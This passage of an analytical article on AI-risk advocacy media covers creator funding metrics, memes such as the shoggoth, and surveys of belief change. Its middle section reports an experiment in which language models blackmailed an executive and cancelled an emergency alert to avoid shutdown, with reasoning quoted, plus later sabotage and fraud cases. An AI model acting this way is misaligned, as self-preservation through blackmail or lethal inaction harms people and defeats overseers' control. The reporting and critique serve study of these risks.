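Trazzi's clips rank first on views by a wide margin, though they scored very low in the original ranking. The institute's podcast looks strong only because its total in the data includes all 17 million views on the institute's channel, which also hosts several popular short films. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast itself, which would give it about 2 views per dollar. AI in Context and AI Species do well under any counting method, and a funder could rely on that more safely than on any exact position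 in the table.

Spartz defended longer videos by pointing to what advertisers pay. YouTube advertising brings in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, and short clips earn 10 to 100 times less. Sponsors pay more, perhaps $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views. Companies lose money if they misjudge what views are worth, so their prices are decent evidence that short clips rarely get people to buy things or join anything. Part of the gap exists because YouTube fits more advertisements into a longer video. Matt Brooks argued that short clips serve a different purpose, reaching people who have never heard of AI risk and prompting the platform to show them more of it, while many podcast listeners already agree. Of the 1.4 million people who saw Trazzi's most popular clip, 15.5% watched to the end and about 11,000 became followers.

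Nobody in the argument thought that watching was the goal. One critic compared counting viewer-minutes to counting bed nets handed out instead of cases of malaria prevented. Abramovitch accepted that a funder wants viewers to think, change careers, protest or write to the government, but defended time watched as an imperfect stand-in. In this view, people seldom act on a clip that lasts seconds, and often spend one to three years in contact with an idea before they change careers.

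Counting the actions viewers take can show differences that viewer-minutes don't measure. Trazzi described a video by the animator Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. ControlAI's video with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, reached many more people but produced fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations talked about little except sending the email, while the other video explained the risk in general. However, sending an email through a ready-made form takes very little effort, and the people who did so may already have been worried.

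The measure also includes only channels that survived. A donor who funds ten beginners also pays for the ones who give up, which lowers the average return. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, complained that the measure undervalues young channels, which have costs now but may find most of their viewers later. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict a lot of it.

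### What 80,000 Hours learned from its own channel

The fullest accounts from inside a single project come from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. In December 2025 it reviewed the first two long videos on its channel, AI in Context. One retold the *AI 2027* scenario, and the other covered the episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
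|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video got about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, Abramovitch and Chen's unit, before any quality scores were applied. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. It credits the video's success to the story, the cinematic look, a strong opening and constant testing of titles and thumbnails, but it also announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, a head start most new channels don't have. Praise from a famous creator seems to have mattered less. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, and the team found no clear effect on views, though many people said they had subscribed because of him.

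The review estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention than readers do, but most of them would never have found the website. On these estimates, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33 for the *AI 2027* video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the MechaHitler video. 80,000 Hours considers even the worst case fairly cheap compared with its other programmes. But an organisation that advises on careers naturally values viewers by how likely they are to change career, so a group that wants votes or petition signatures would need its own conversion rate.

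The team admits that it has little data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards, and that it does not yet know what it wants viewers to do. A commenter who works on animal welfare said that movement has made many documentaries, and some funders want more, without clear evidence that they help animals cost-effectively.

80,000 Hours' first two videos later passed 10 million and 3 million views. When introducing the third, the team said it had felt it was "circling around the central message" in the first two and wanted to go through the whole argument at least once.

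## What memes and short videos leave out

80,000 Hours had about half an hour for each of its first two videos and still felt that it had only talked around its central message. A meme has one picture and perhaps a dozen words. That can be enough because the maker only states or hints at a conclusion, and readers supply the missing steps from what they already know.

At a Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in July 2026, Transformer's reporter saw a sign that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". The sign includes only the fourth of the five steps in the extinction argument, that people could die. Readers who know the other steps will understand it to mean that the people racing to build superintelligence wouldn't survive it either. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home three months earlier, and a passer-by who didn't know the other steps could have taken the sign for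 a threat.

People share memes because they find them funny or frightening, or to show which side they are on, but rarely because the reasoning is complete. A funnier version that omits a premise will therefore tend to spread further than the original. This process doesn't particularly favour false claims, but it doesn't filter them out.

### The shoggoth

Probably the best-known AI safety meme shows a monster with tentacles and many eyes, wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster is a shoggoth, from H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 story *At the Mountains of Madness*, in which shape-shifting slaves bring down the ancient civilisation that created them. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, traced the meme through 1,271 posts on X. A user called TetraspaceWest posted the original, a crude Microsoft Paint drawing, in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. It shows two shoggoths, one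 labelled "GPT-3" and a masked one labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. The joke is that RLHF makes a chatbot pleasant without changing what is underneath.

The shoggoth conveys part of the second step, that developers can see how a model behaves but can't be sure what it will pursue, faster than a paragraph could. It leaves out the first step, because it depicted GPT-3, which was nowhere near superintelligence, and the fifth, because it includes no call to action. Readers who know Lovecraft can work out the third and fourth from the fate of the civilisation that created the shoggoths. Others just see something horrible and may conclude that the danger is an evil machine, though the campaigners' argument requires only an indifferent one.

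The shoggoth picture may also mislead people about how chatbots work, because it suggests a single creature with its own nature behind the mask. *What is a shoggoth?*, an explainer from the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, points out that tricking a chatbot out of its usual character often just uncovers another mask. There may be no stable creature underneath. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, contrast the masked shoggoth with another view, in which the model is like a simulation engine and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The engine has no aims of its own and only works out what such a person would probably do. They find it useful to think of the assistant as a character but are unsure how much of a model's behaviour that explains. The shoggoth picture isn't exactly wrong, but it assumes one answer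 to an open question, and most people who share it probably don't notice.

The shoggoth meme's meaning changed quickly as it spread. TetraspaceWest drew the masked monster in reply to a post about GPT-3 as a mirror of humanity. In January 2023 another user gave it a speech bubble blaming the company that built it. In February an artist known as anthrupad labelled each part of the creature with a stage of training, and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used this version in an explanatory thread that received nearly 700,000 views. Others used a "shoggoth girlfriend" to portray women as manipulative and only pretending to listen.

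Goujon and Ricci distinguish using the shoggoth to explain how models work from using it to signal membership in a community, and they compare the early versions to a password. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), an AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop called it "the most important meme in A.I." The online RLHF Book describes the meme as stronger than ever in many ways, but now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

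### The paperclip maximiser

Know Your Meme's *What Is The 'Waluigi Effect,' 'Roko's Basilisk,' 'Paperclip Maximizer' And 'Shoggoth'?* (March 2023) explained both the shoggoth and the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips, including people. The thought experiment covers the third and fourth steps better than the shoggoth does, because the AI takes over in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal and kills people without hating them.

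It distorts the second step, though. Listeners tend to imagine that someone gave a machine a stupid order and the machine took it too literally, a problem that more careful wording would fix. But campaigners worry that developers can't reliably give a model any goal, however well they word it.

Marks and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that the model's later training had rewarded such a goal, and think it more likely that the model was imitating AI characters in the text it had learned from. A screenshot of the answer would work well as a meme, but anyone who took it for a confession would be mistaken.

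### An account for people who get the joke

The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, also known as AI Safety Memes, posts jokes and warnings about extinction. Its name is an in-joke among people worried about extinction, some of whom adopted the word "notkilleveryoneism" because they felt "AI safety" had come to cover too many lesser problems. AISafety.info hosts an indexed collection of memes, mostly from this account, compiled by Victor Li and others. A forum user called plex, who announced the collection, thinks memes can at their best convey key points "in a sticky and easily sharable form". An index is most useful to people who already know the argument and want a picture to go with it.

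*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post by Thane Ruthenis, uses the account as an example of what not to do. Ruthenis complains that the account speaks mostly to Twitter users, constantly calls AI models "shoggoths" without explanation, and seems designed to create an echo chamber of terrified fanatics. Ruthenis also gives a reason to think a bad meme is worse than none. Research summarised in the post suggests that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time, so someone whose first contact with extinction risk is a baffling joke may be harder to convince later.

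The account's author doesn't seem to have replied. In the comments, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks, called online communication about them "firmly net positive", explicitly including this account. One reason was that journalists also use X, so a joke too obscure for the public might still prompt an article that the public would understand. But the founder also reported that longer items had larger effects in the Observatory's own research, which doesn't favour memes. Another commenter said that a list of large protests came from "a shoggoth", meaning a chatbot, and nobody in the discussion asked what the word meant.

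### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, but it flopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz told an audience of creators in Berkeley that he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The earlier title is probably the one still used in the heading of his reference list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. The later one is "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown".

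In the experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers put 16 models from several companies into simulated workplaces. The model read company emails and learned that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and would shut it down at five o'clock. Claude and Gemini had the highest blackmail rates, at 96%, and Llama 4's was 12%, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*.

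The "murder" comes from a further scenario, which the software developer Simon Willison called "particularly contrived". Kyle is trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. An automatic alert goes to the emergency services, and the model has a tool to cancel it. Most of the models cancelled the alert. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes the reasoning of GPT-4.5, one of these models. It wrote that Kyle intended to harm American interests by replacing it and that his incapacity was a chance to prevent this.

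So "murder" has some basis, because the models took a step that would have killed a real person, and at least one of them wrote down a motive. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, also wrote that they "opted to kill Kyle". But "literally" is false, because Kyle didn't exist and nobody was in danger. The blackmail title had the same fault, since no AI had blackmailed a researcher. The models' behavior still deserves attention, just as an airline should take notice when a pilot crashes a flight simulator.

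Spartz explains in the video that researchers had set up a scenario, but not how tightly they had restricted it. In the transcript printed in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), he calls the prompts "totally neutral" and tells viewers that the researchers didn't bias the models in any way. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers wrote that they had deliberately limited the options and "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They added that real deployments usually offer a model other options, such as telling users about the problem. Both accounts can be partly right, because a prompt can avoid suggesting blackmail while the scenario leaves the model few alternatives. But viewers who hear only Spartz's account will overestimate how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

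Some of Spartz's other claims are also inaccurate or unsupported. He puts the blackmail rate of the remaining models at around 80%, which ignores Llama 4. He tells viewers that "the godfathers of AI" endorse the results, but his reference list includes no source for an endorsement, and he dates his clips of Hinton and Bengio to 2024, before Anthropic published the experiment. He is careful elsewhere, reporting that an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and that the rate was only 6.5% when the model believed it was in a test, against 55% when it believed the situation was real.

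The video contains much more of the extinction argument than its title does. In about 14 minutes, Spartz explains how training can reward cheating and why a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, then points viewers to another video about how a superintelligence could take over. Most of this comes late. People who watched 80,000 Hours' first two videos saw about a third of them on average. If that also holds for Spartz's video, the average viewer left after roughly four and a half minutes. According to the timestamps in his reference list, that viewer would have seen the blackmail and server room examples, but not the instruction that reduced the blackmail (5:13), how developers train models (6:16) or resistance to shutdown (12:12). Some viewers leave after ten seconds and others stay to the end, but the frightening examples must still reach many more people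 than the reasoning does.

It is hard to know how much the new title contributed, because the Inquirer's report doesn't give the view count before the change and videos sometimes take off late for other reasons. A creator could find out by testing an alarming title against an accurate one.

### Shortening and error

Spartz could have been accurate by adding a few words. "AI lets its boss die in a simulation" leaves out nearly everything about the experiment, but it isn't false. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original report, describes the earlier work as "experimental scenarios where models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down". It adds cases in which newer models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled things. Mislabelling may be harder to turn into a title that 10 million people click on, but the newer cases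 suggest that the worry behind the video has held up.

One way to tell harmless shortening from error is to ask whether people who later read the full account would have to unlearn anything. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement passes this test because it leaves out the mechanism without misleading readers. MIRI's film passes for the same reason, whatever its other weaknesses. Spartz's title fails because anyone who believed it would think there had been a victim, and the paperclip story fails because it teaches people that the trouble with alignment lies in badly worded orders. Nobody can be sure yet about the shoggoth. A fidelity score like Abramovitch and Chen's doesn't make this distinction, since leaving out a step and getting it wrong both lower the score.

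Such errors also matter more for these campaigns than for most, because Soares and MIRI rely on a reputation for candour. A journalist who clicks on "literally attempted murder" and learns that it happened in a simulation has reason to doubt the next warning, even if that one is about a real break-in.

### A correction with six million views

Corrections can spread widely too, not just exaggerations. Avisha NessAiver's TikTok correcting a popular belief about data centres' water use got 6 million views and more than 800,000 likes. Andy Masley had written an influential, nearly book-length essay on the subject, which got 452 likes on Substack. The like counts aren't really comparable, since liking a video takes less effort than reading a long essay, and the essay's readers surely learned more. Still, the video reached a far larger audience than the essay could have.

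NessAiver then posted a second clip that added nuance to the first. Transformer doesn't report how many people watched it. Feeds show each clip separately, so people who saw the first may not have seen the second, and a qualification is seldom as entertaining as a debunking. An essayist can add a caveat for every later reader by editing the page, but a video maker can usually change only the title and description of a published video. That would still be enough to remove "literally" from Spartz's.

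### Whether memes persuade anyone

Most experiments on memes concern politicians and parties. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a paper about AI-generated images in that year's American election, briefly reviews them. In one experiment, memes attacking Justin Trudeau in the 2019 Canadian election had marginal effects. Other experiments, including some that followed people over time, found minimal effects and some evidence of backlash among people who identified strongly with a party. A study of memes about COVID-19, however, found them persuasive. The review gives no figures for these results, so it is hard to tell how small the "minimal" effects were, but they don't suggest that a political meme changes many minds.

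The results may only partly apply to extinction risk. Canadians had already made up their minds about Trudeau, but many people have no settled view about superintelligence, so they should be easier to persuade. The subject is also less partisan than a prime minister, so backlash may be weaker. But people new to the subject are also the least able to fill in the steps a meme leaves out. A joke about RLHF can't persuade someone who has never heard of it, and those who get the joke probably agree already. A meme like the original shoggoth is therefore better at strengthening ties within a community than at bringing in new people. Anthrupad's labelled version is a partial exception, because the labels give newcomers some of the background they lack.

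*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which political scientists at Columbia University encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators for five months on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The researchers compared these participants with a control group and several placebo groups on political attitudes, voting and trust. The experiment is much more relevant to fellowships for creators than to memes, because an effect of following someone for months could come from trust in that person, which seeing one anonymous picture can't build.

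### Where a hook leads

Most people who defend jokes and alarming titles see them as a way to attract viewers who would never have started with an essay, not as enough to make the case by themselves. Some of those viewers go on to fuller material. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, an organiser of the Berkeley boot camp writes that using style to get people to engage with an argument at all seems mostly fine, but using it to make the argument more convincing does not.

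By that standard, an amusing meme is acceptable and so, perhaps, is the word "murder" in a title, since the title is meant to get people to click. But a title also makes a claim, which people may remember even if they scroll past. CJ the X, who advised MIRI, would tolerate more of this. CJ told Transformer that the campaigners need "to be losing control of the narrative", and doubted that they were willing to "let go of being right". That may be good advice about tone and who gets to speak, but it is riskier when applied to facts, because people who share a false claim will do so without the context that a later video might provide.

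Little is known about how often the hook works. Spartz ends his video by directing viewers to another one, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many went on to watch it. The nearest figure comes from Michaël Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip, where about 0.8% of viewers became followers. Following an account is also easier than watching a long explanation. Some of the viewers who didn't follow may have looked the subject up elsewhere, but the clip was probably all that most of them saw about it.

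## Do these messages change what people believe?

Researchers have tested articles, talks and written arguments about AI risk far more often than memes or short clips. In nearly every study, people on average rated the risk higher straight after reading or listening, but it is less clear by how much. In one survey the average estimate rose by just over one percentage point, while in another, four people in five said they had become more concerned. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers measured the change.

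### Why a comparison group matters

Many of these studies are pre-post surveys, which ask the same people the same questions before and after they see a message. These surveys can overstate the message's effect, because some people may think harder the second time and others may guess that a researcher who asks twice hopes for a higher number. Suppose 100 people put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% on average, then at 22% after reading an article about it. Another 100 people read about beekeeping instead, and their average rises from 15% to 18%. In this invented example, the article itself added about 4 points, but a survey of only its readers would show an increase of 7.

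A controlled experiment includes a group like the beekeeping readers. Researchers randomly assign people either to see the message or to join a control group, which sees nothing or something unrelated, and then compare the groups' answers. Anything else that raises the answers should raise them in both groups. The method isn't perfect, because people who have just read a warning can guess what the researcher expects more easily than people who have read about bees.

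### Fear, hope and a control group

The closest thing to a proper test of extinction messages is Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. One article covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

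People then rated extinction risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised the ratings most and the hopeful one least. In the control group, 2% answered 7, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Readers of that article were also only a third as likely as the control group to answer 1.

This result is hard to reconcile with the terror management theory that Trippenbach and colleagues favour, which predicts that the most frightening article would persuade readers least. Readers did find that article less credible than the others, which somewhat reduced its effect, but it was the most persuasive overall. A one-line slogan might still provoke the reaction the theory predicts, because it has less room for explanation than an article.

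The frightening article had less of an advantage when Roniger asked about policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because it convinced them that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look up the risks or bring them up in conversation. A group like MIRI, which wants a halt, has more reason to frighten people than a group that wants a regulator.

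A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that Roniger used only one article for each tone, so something other than emotion could explain the differences. The dissertation was also a first study, done over one summer, and Roniger admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which raises the chance that some results look significant by luck. Roniger found it hard to draw solid recommendations from it. The basic finding that warnings raise perceived risk is more reliable than the details, since Hoes and Gilardi found a similar modest rise in their much larger experiments with headlines.

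### Eight pages of warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that used much longer readings. Its main purpose was to test whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. The researchers kept the data from the 815 people who passed a reading test.

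Most participants read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these texts described the systems in human-like terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and half used plainer wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group, 97 people after exclusions, read about AI's dangers in excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail experiment.

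The table shows the average change on five-point scales. Where a cell has two figures, the human-like version comes first.

| What people rated | Text on dangers | Texts on language models | Texts on recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
| How well testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

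The text on dangers clearly lowered people's opinion of AI. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. The data on society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not, and the data on safety testing were 37 times more likely. But a fall of 0.40 is only a tenth of the scale's range, and it came after people had read more than they would of most campaign material.

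The slight drop in the bottom row almost certainly comes from a change in the questions, rather than from eight pages of warnings reassuring people about losing control. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked people to judge mild statements before the reading, such as that AI systems can influence opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group because the later statements were harder to accept, and it fell least among those who had read about dangers.

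The warnings seem to have raised fear of losing control by 0.15 to 0.27 points compared with the language-model texts, and by 0.55 to 0.61 points compared with the recommendation texts. Hou and colleagues reported no test of these differences. They looked only at the change within the danger group, where the Bayes factor of 0.68 was inconclusive. With 97 readers, the smaller gaps could easily be noise. The clearest results therefore concern people's general opinion of AI and of safety testing, and none of the questions were about extinction.

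Human-like wording made almost no difference. When the researchers pooled both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 things they measured and was inconclusive on the other. Campaigners who write that an AI "wants" or "decides" something probably gain little from it, at least from a single reading, and the study offers little support to critics who blame such verbs for public fear. However, these results may not apply to far stronger images, such as the shoggoth, or to the effect of encountering this language over years rather than half an hour.

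### A sham argument and some counterarguments

People change their minds much less when they read one short argument. The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points in the main poll. Most people (65%) gave the same answer as before, while 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

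The arguments may have caused little of even that small rise. AI Impacts included a sham among the eleven, presented as a reason to fear AI although its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. Only two arguments did worse at raising estimates, and both were about real dangers. Some individual answers are baffling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

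The least effective argument was that experts are worried, which campaigners use most and which underlies the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. A reader of the report suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts', because the text they read included an expert estimate of around 5% for the chance of extinction, while participants had started at 24% on average. If that is right, the Center's statement is better off without a number, and a campaign that quotes the median researcher's estimate could reassure the people it means to alarm. The arguments that raised estimates most were about dangerous tools, the speed of change and human institutions getting out of control. Arguments about AI as a rival species raised them less.

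People's estimates also changed more, both up and down, when they answered with a slider, perhaps because they couldn't find the same spot twice. They gave lower estimates when they had to click on a range.

In an early version of the survey, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who read these, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. The sample was small, and AI Impacts changed the text between polls instead of assigning people at random, so other differences could have contributed. But the reversal suggests that counterarguments may undo a campaign's effect. MIRI can show its film without an opponent replying, but viewers will come across replies later, some from super PACs with large budgets. One reader proposed adding an answer to each counterargument, which might cancel the counterargument's effect or might simply reverse the estimates again.

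### Before and after, with nothing in between

The Existential Risk Observatory has run the largest before-and-after surveys on the subject. In its first study, it showed videos and articles about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch people, 50 in each of ten surveys. Its *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, and women's estimates rose more than men's.

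That is five times the increase AI Impacts found. The items were longer than a single short argument and may have been better. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have risen without the items. The participants came from Prolific, whose American users are unusually liberal and educated. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's post put the share who had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump at 74%.

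Existential Risk Observatory also asked people to name three events that could wipe out humanity. It counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. On average, 40% did, ranging from 26% to 64% for different items. But it grouped people who ranked AI lower with those who didn't change, so the 40% is not a net gain. Under the same rule, 20% of people in the main AI Impacts poll would have counted as more aware, and the 15% who moved in the opposite direction would have been ignored.

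The researchers set out to examine country of residence among other factors. In their summary, they report differences by sex and education but none between Americans and Dutch people. Such a difference would have been hard to interpret because participants in the two countries did not see the same material. Two of the six items were articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which few Americans could have read.

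A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports increases for all of them. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 11 points, the most of any item, while another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Longer items and items from outlets that readers trusted tended to have larger effects, though both patterns had exceptions.

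Comparing the items with each other is a little safer than trusting any of the totals, because every group answered the same questions twice, which should have inflated all their results equally. Yudkowsky's message was the bluntest and apparently the most effective, which gives Soares some support. However, only 50 people read each item, and a few large jumps can move the average of so small a group. The mean rose noticeably more than the median for the CNN and Fox News items, which suggests that this happened there.

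Before being shown anything, about 7% of participants in the first study and 12% in the second named AI among their three possible causes of extinction. This surprised readers of the first summary, who had assumed that everybody knew *The Terminator*. The awareness gap Andrea Miotti describes was real then, in that people who had seen the films didn't think of AI when asked about real dangers. But these figures are more than three years old, from when ChatGPT had been out for only a few months.

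### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a conversation of about 35 minutes afterwards, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put objections to Soares, and the audience then asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The survey question covered extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference.

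The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which Kestin and Soares write as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Both figures are correct. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it can move much more than the mean. For example, if five people answer 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87.5%, the median and the mean are both 50%. If the middle person moves up to 70% and nobody else changes their answer, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by 4.

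Similarly, 61% of the audience at Harvard chose the same band both times. The mean describes the evening better, but it is also approximate because participants chose bands rather than exact numbers. The analysis used the middle of each band, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
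|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

This fits the idea that newcomers are the easiest people to persuade. The fall among experts amounts to two people out of ten, so it means very little. The survey's grouping also has a weakness, because people reported their familiarity only after the event, and someone Soares had just surprised may have decided they hadn't known much before.

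The audience started out far more worried than most people. Before the talk, their average estimate was about 50%, and 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement (96% did afterwards). They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Forty people who filled in the first survey have no matching second one, and unconvinced people may have been less inclined to stay and answer. Everyone who did answer had just listened for an hour to Soares, whose argument the survey was about and who later co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure; anonymous answers reduce that pressure but can't remove it.

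Still, the Harvard audience became more worried despite hearing counterarguments, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. AI Impacts' participants became less worried when they read counterarguments. If a study with a control group found the same difference, that would favour conversations and long interviews over messages short enough for a poster.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

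Wilson, who argues that the public is easy to reach, ran a pilot with 100 Americans but did not survey them beforehand. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts, then said how it had affected them. The texts covered expert opinion, AI systems that follow goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence and a story in which people gradually lose control. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

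People are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and asking how it affected their concern invites them to say that it did. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had been hearing about AI risk for months. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The result confirms only that people say brief explanations shift their opinions, although Wilson describes it as confirming that the explanations do.

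The studies that report how many people became more worried line up roughly by method:

| Study | What people did | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main poll | Gave a probability twice | 20% | 15% |
| Kestin and Soares | Chose a probability band twice | 33% | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | Named causes of extinction twice | 40% | Not counted separately |
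| Wilson | Said how the text had affected them | 79% | – |

The messages also range from a paragraph to an hour with an author, so differences in method can't explain all of the variation in results. But a three-minute text is unlikely to be more than twice as persuasive as an evening with Soares and his critics. The 79% that a campaigner might quote to a funder mostly reflects how the question was worded.

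### What the unconvinced object to

A rise in the estimated probability of extinction may not win over the people who reject the message, because many of them have other objections. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason:

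| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of it | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Some of them might still support strict rules on AI. Younger people were more likely to say that other problems mattered more, often with climate change in mind.

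Only a few respondents dismissed the danger as science fiction, which is surprising given how much campaigners worry about *The Terminator*. More of them thought that AI does only what people program it to do. A message that leaves out the second step of the extinction argument, that developers can't reliably set a model's goals, gives these people no reason to reconsider. Those who answered "not yet", about three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, tended to treat AI's weakness in 2023 as settling the matter. One complained that Siri couldn't take dictation.

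Rethink Priorities cautions that people often make up reasons after they react. People wouldn't write that they disagreed because the thought of death upset them, so the survey can't rule out that some disagreed to avoid that thought. But it also shows plenty of ordinary disagreement that can be explained without avoidance. Extinction came last in the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which may partly reflect the same disagreement.

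### Clips, memes and the following month

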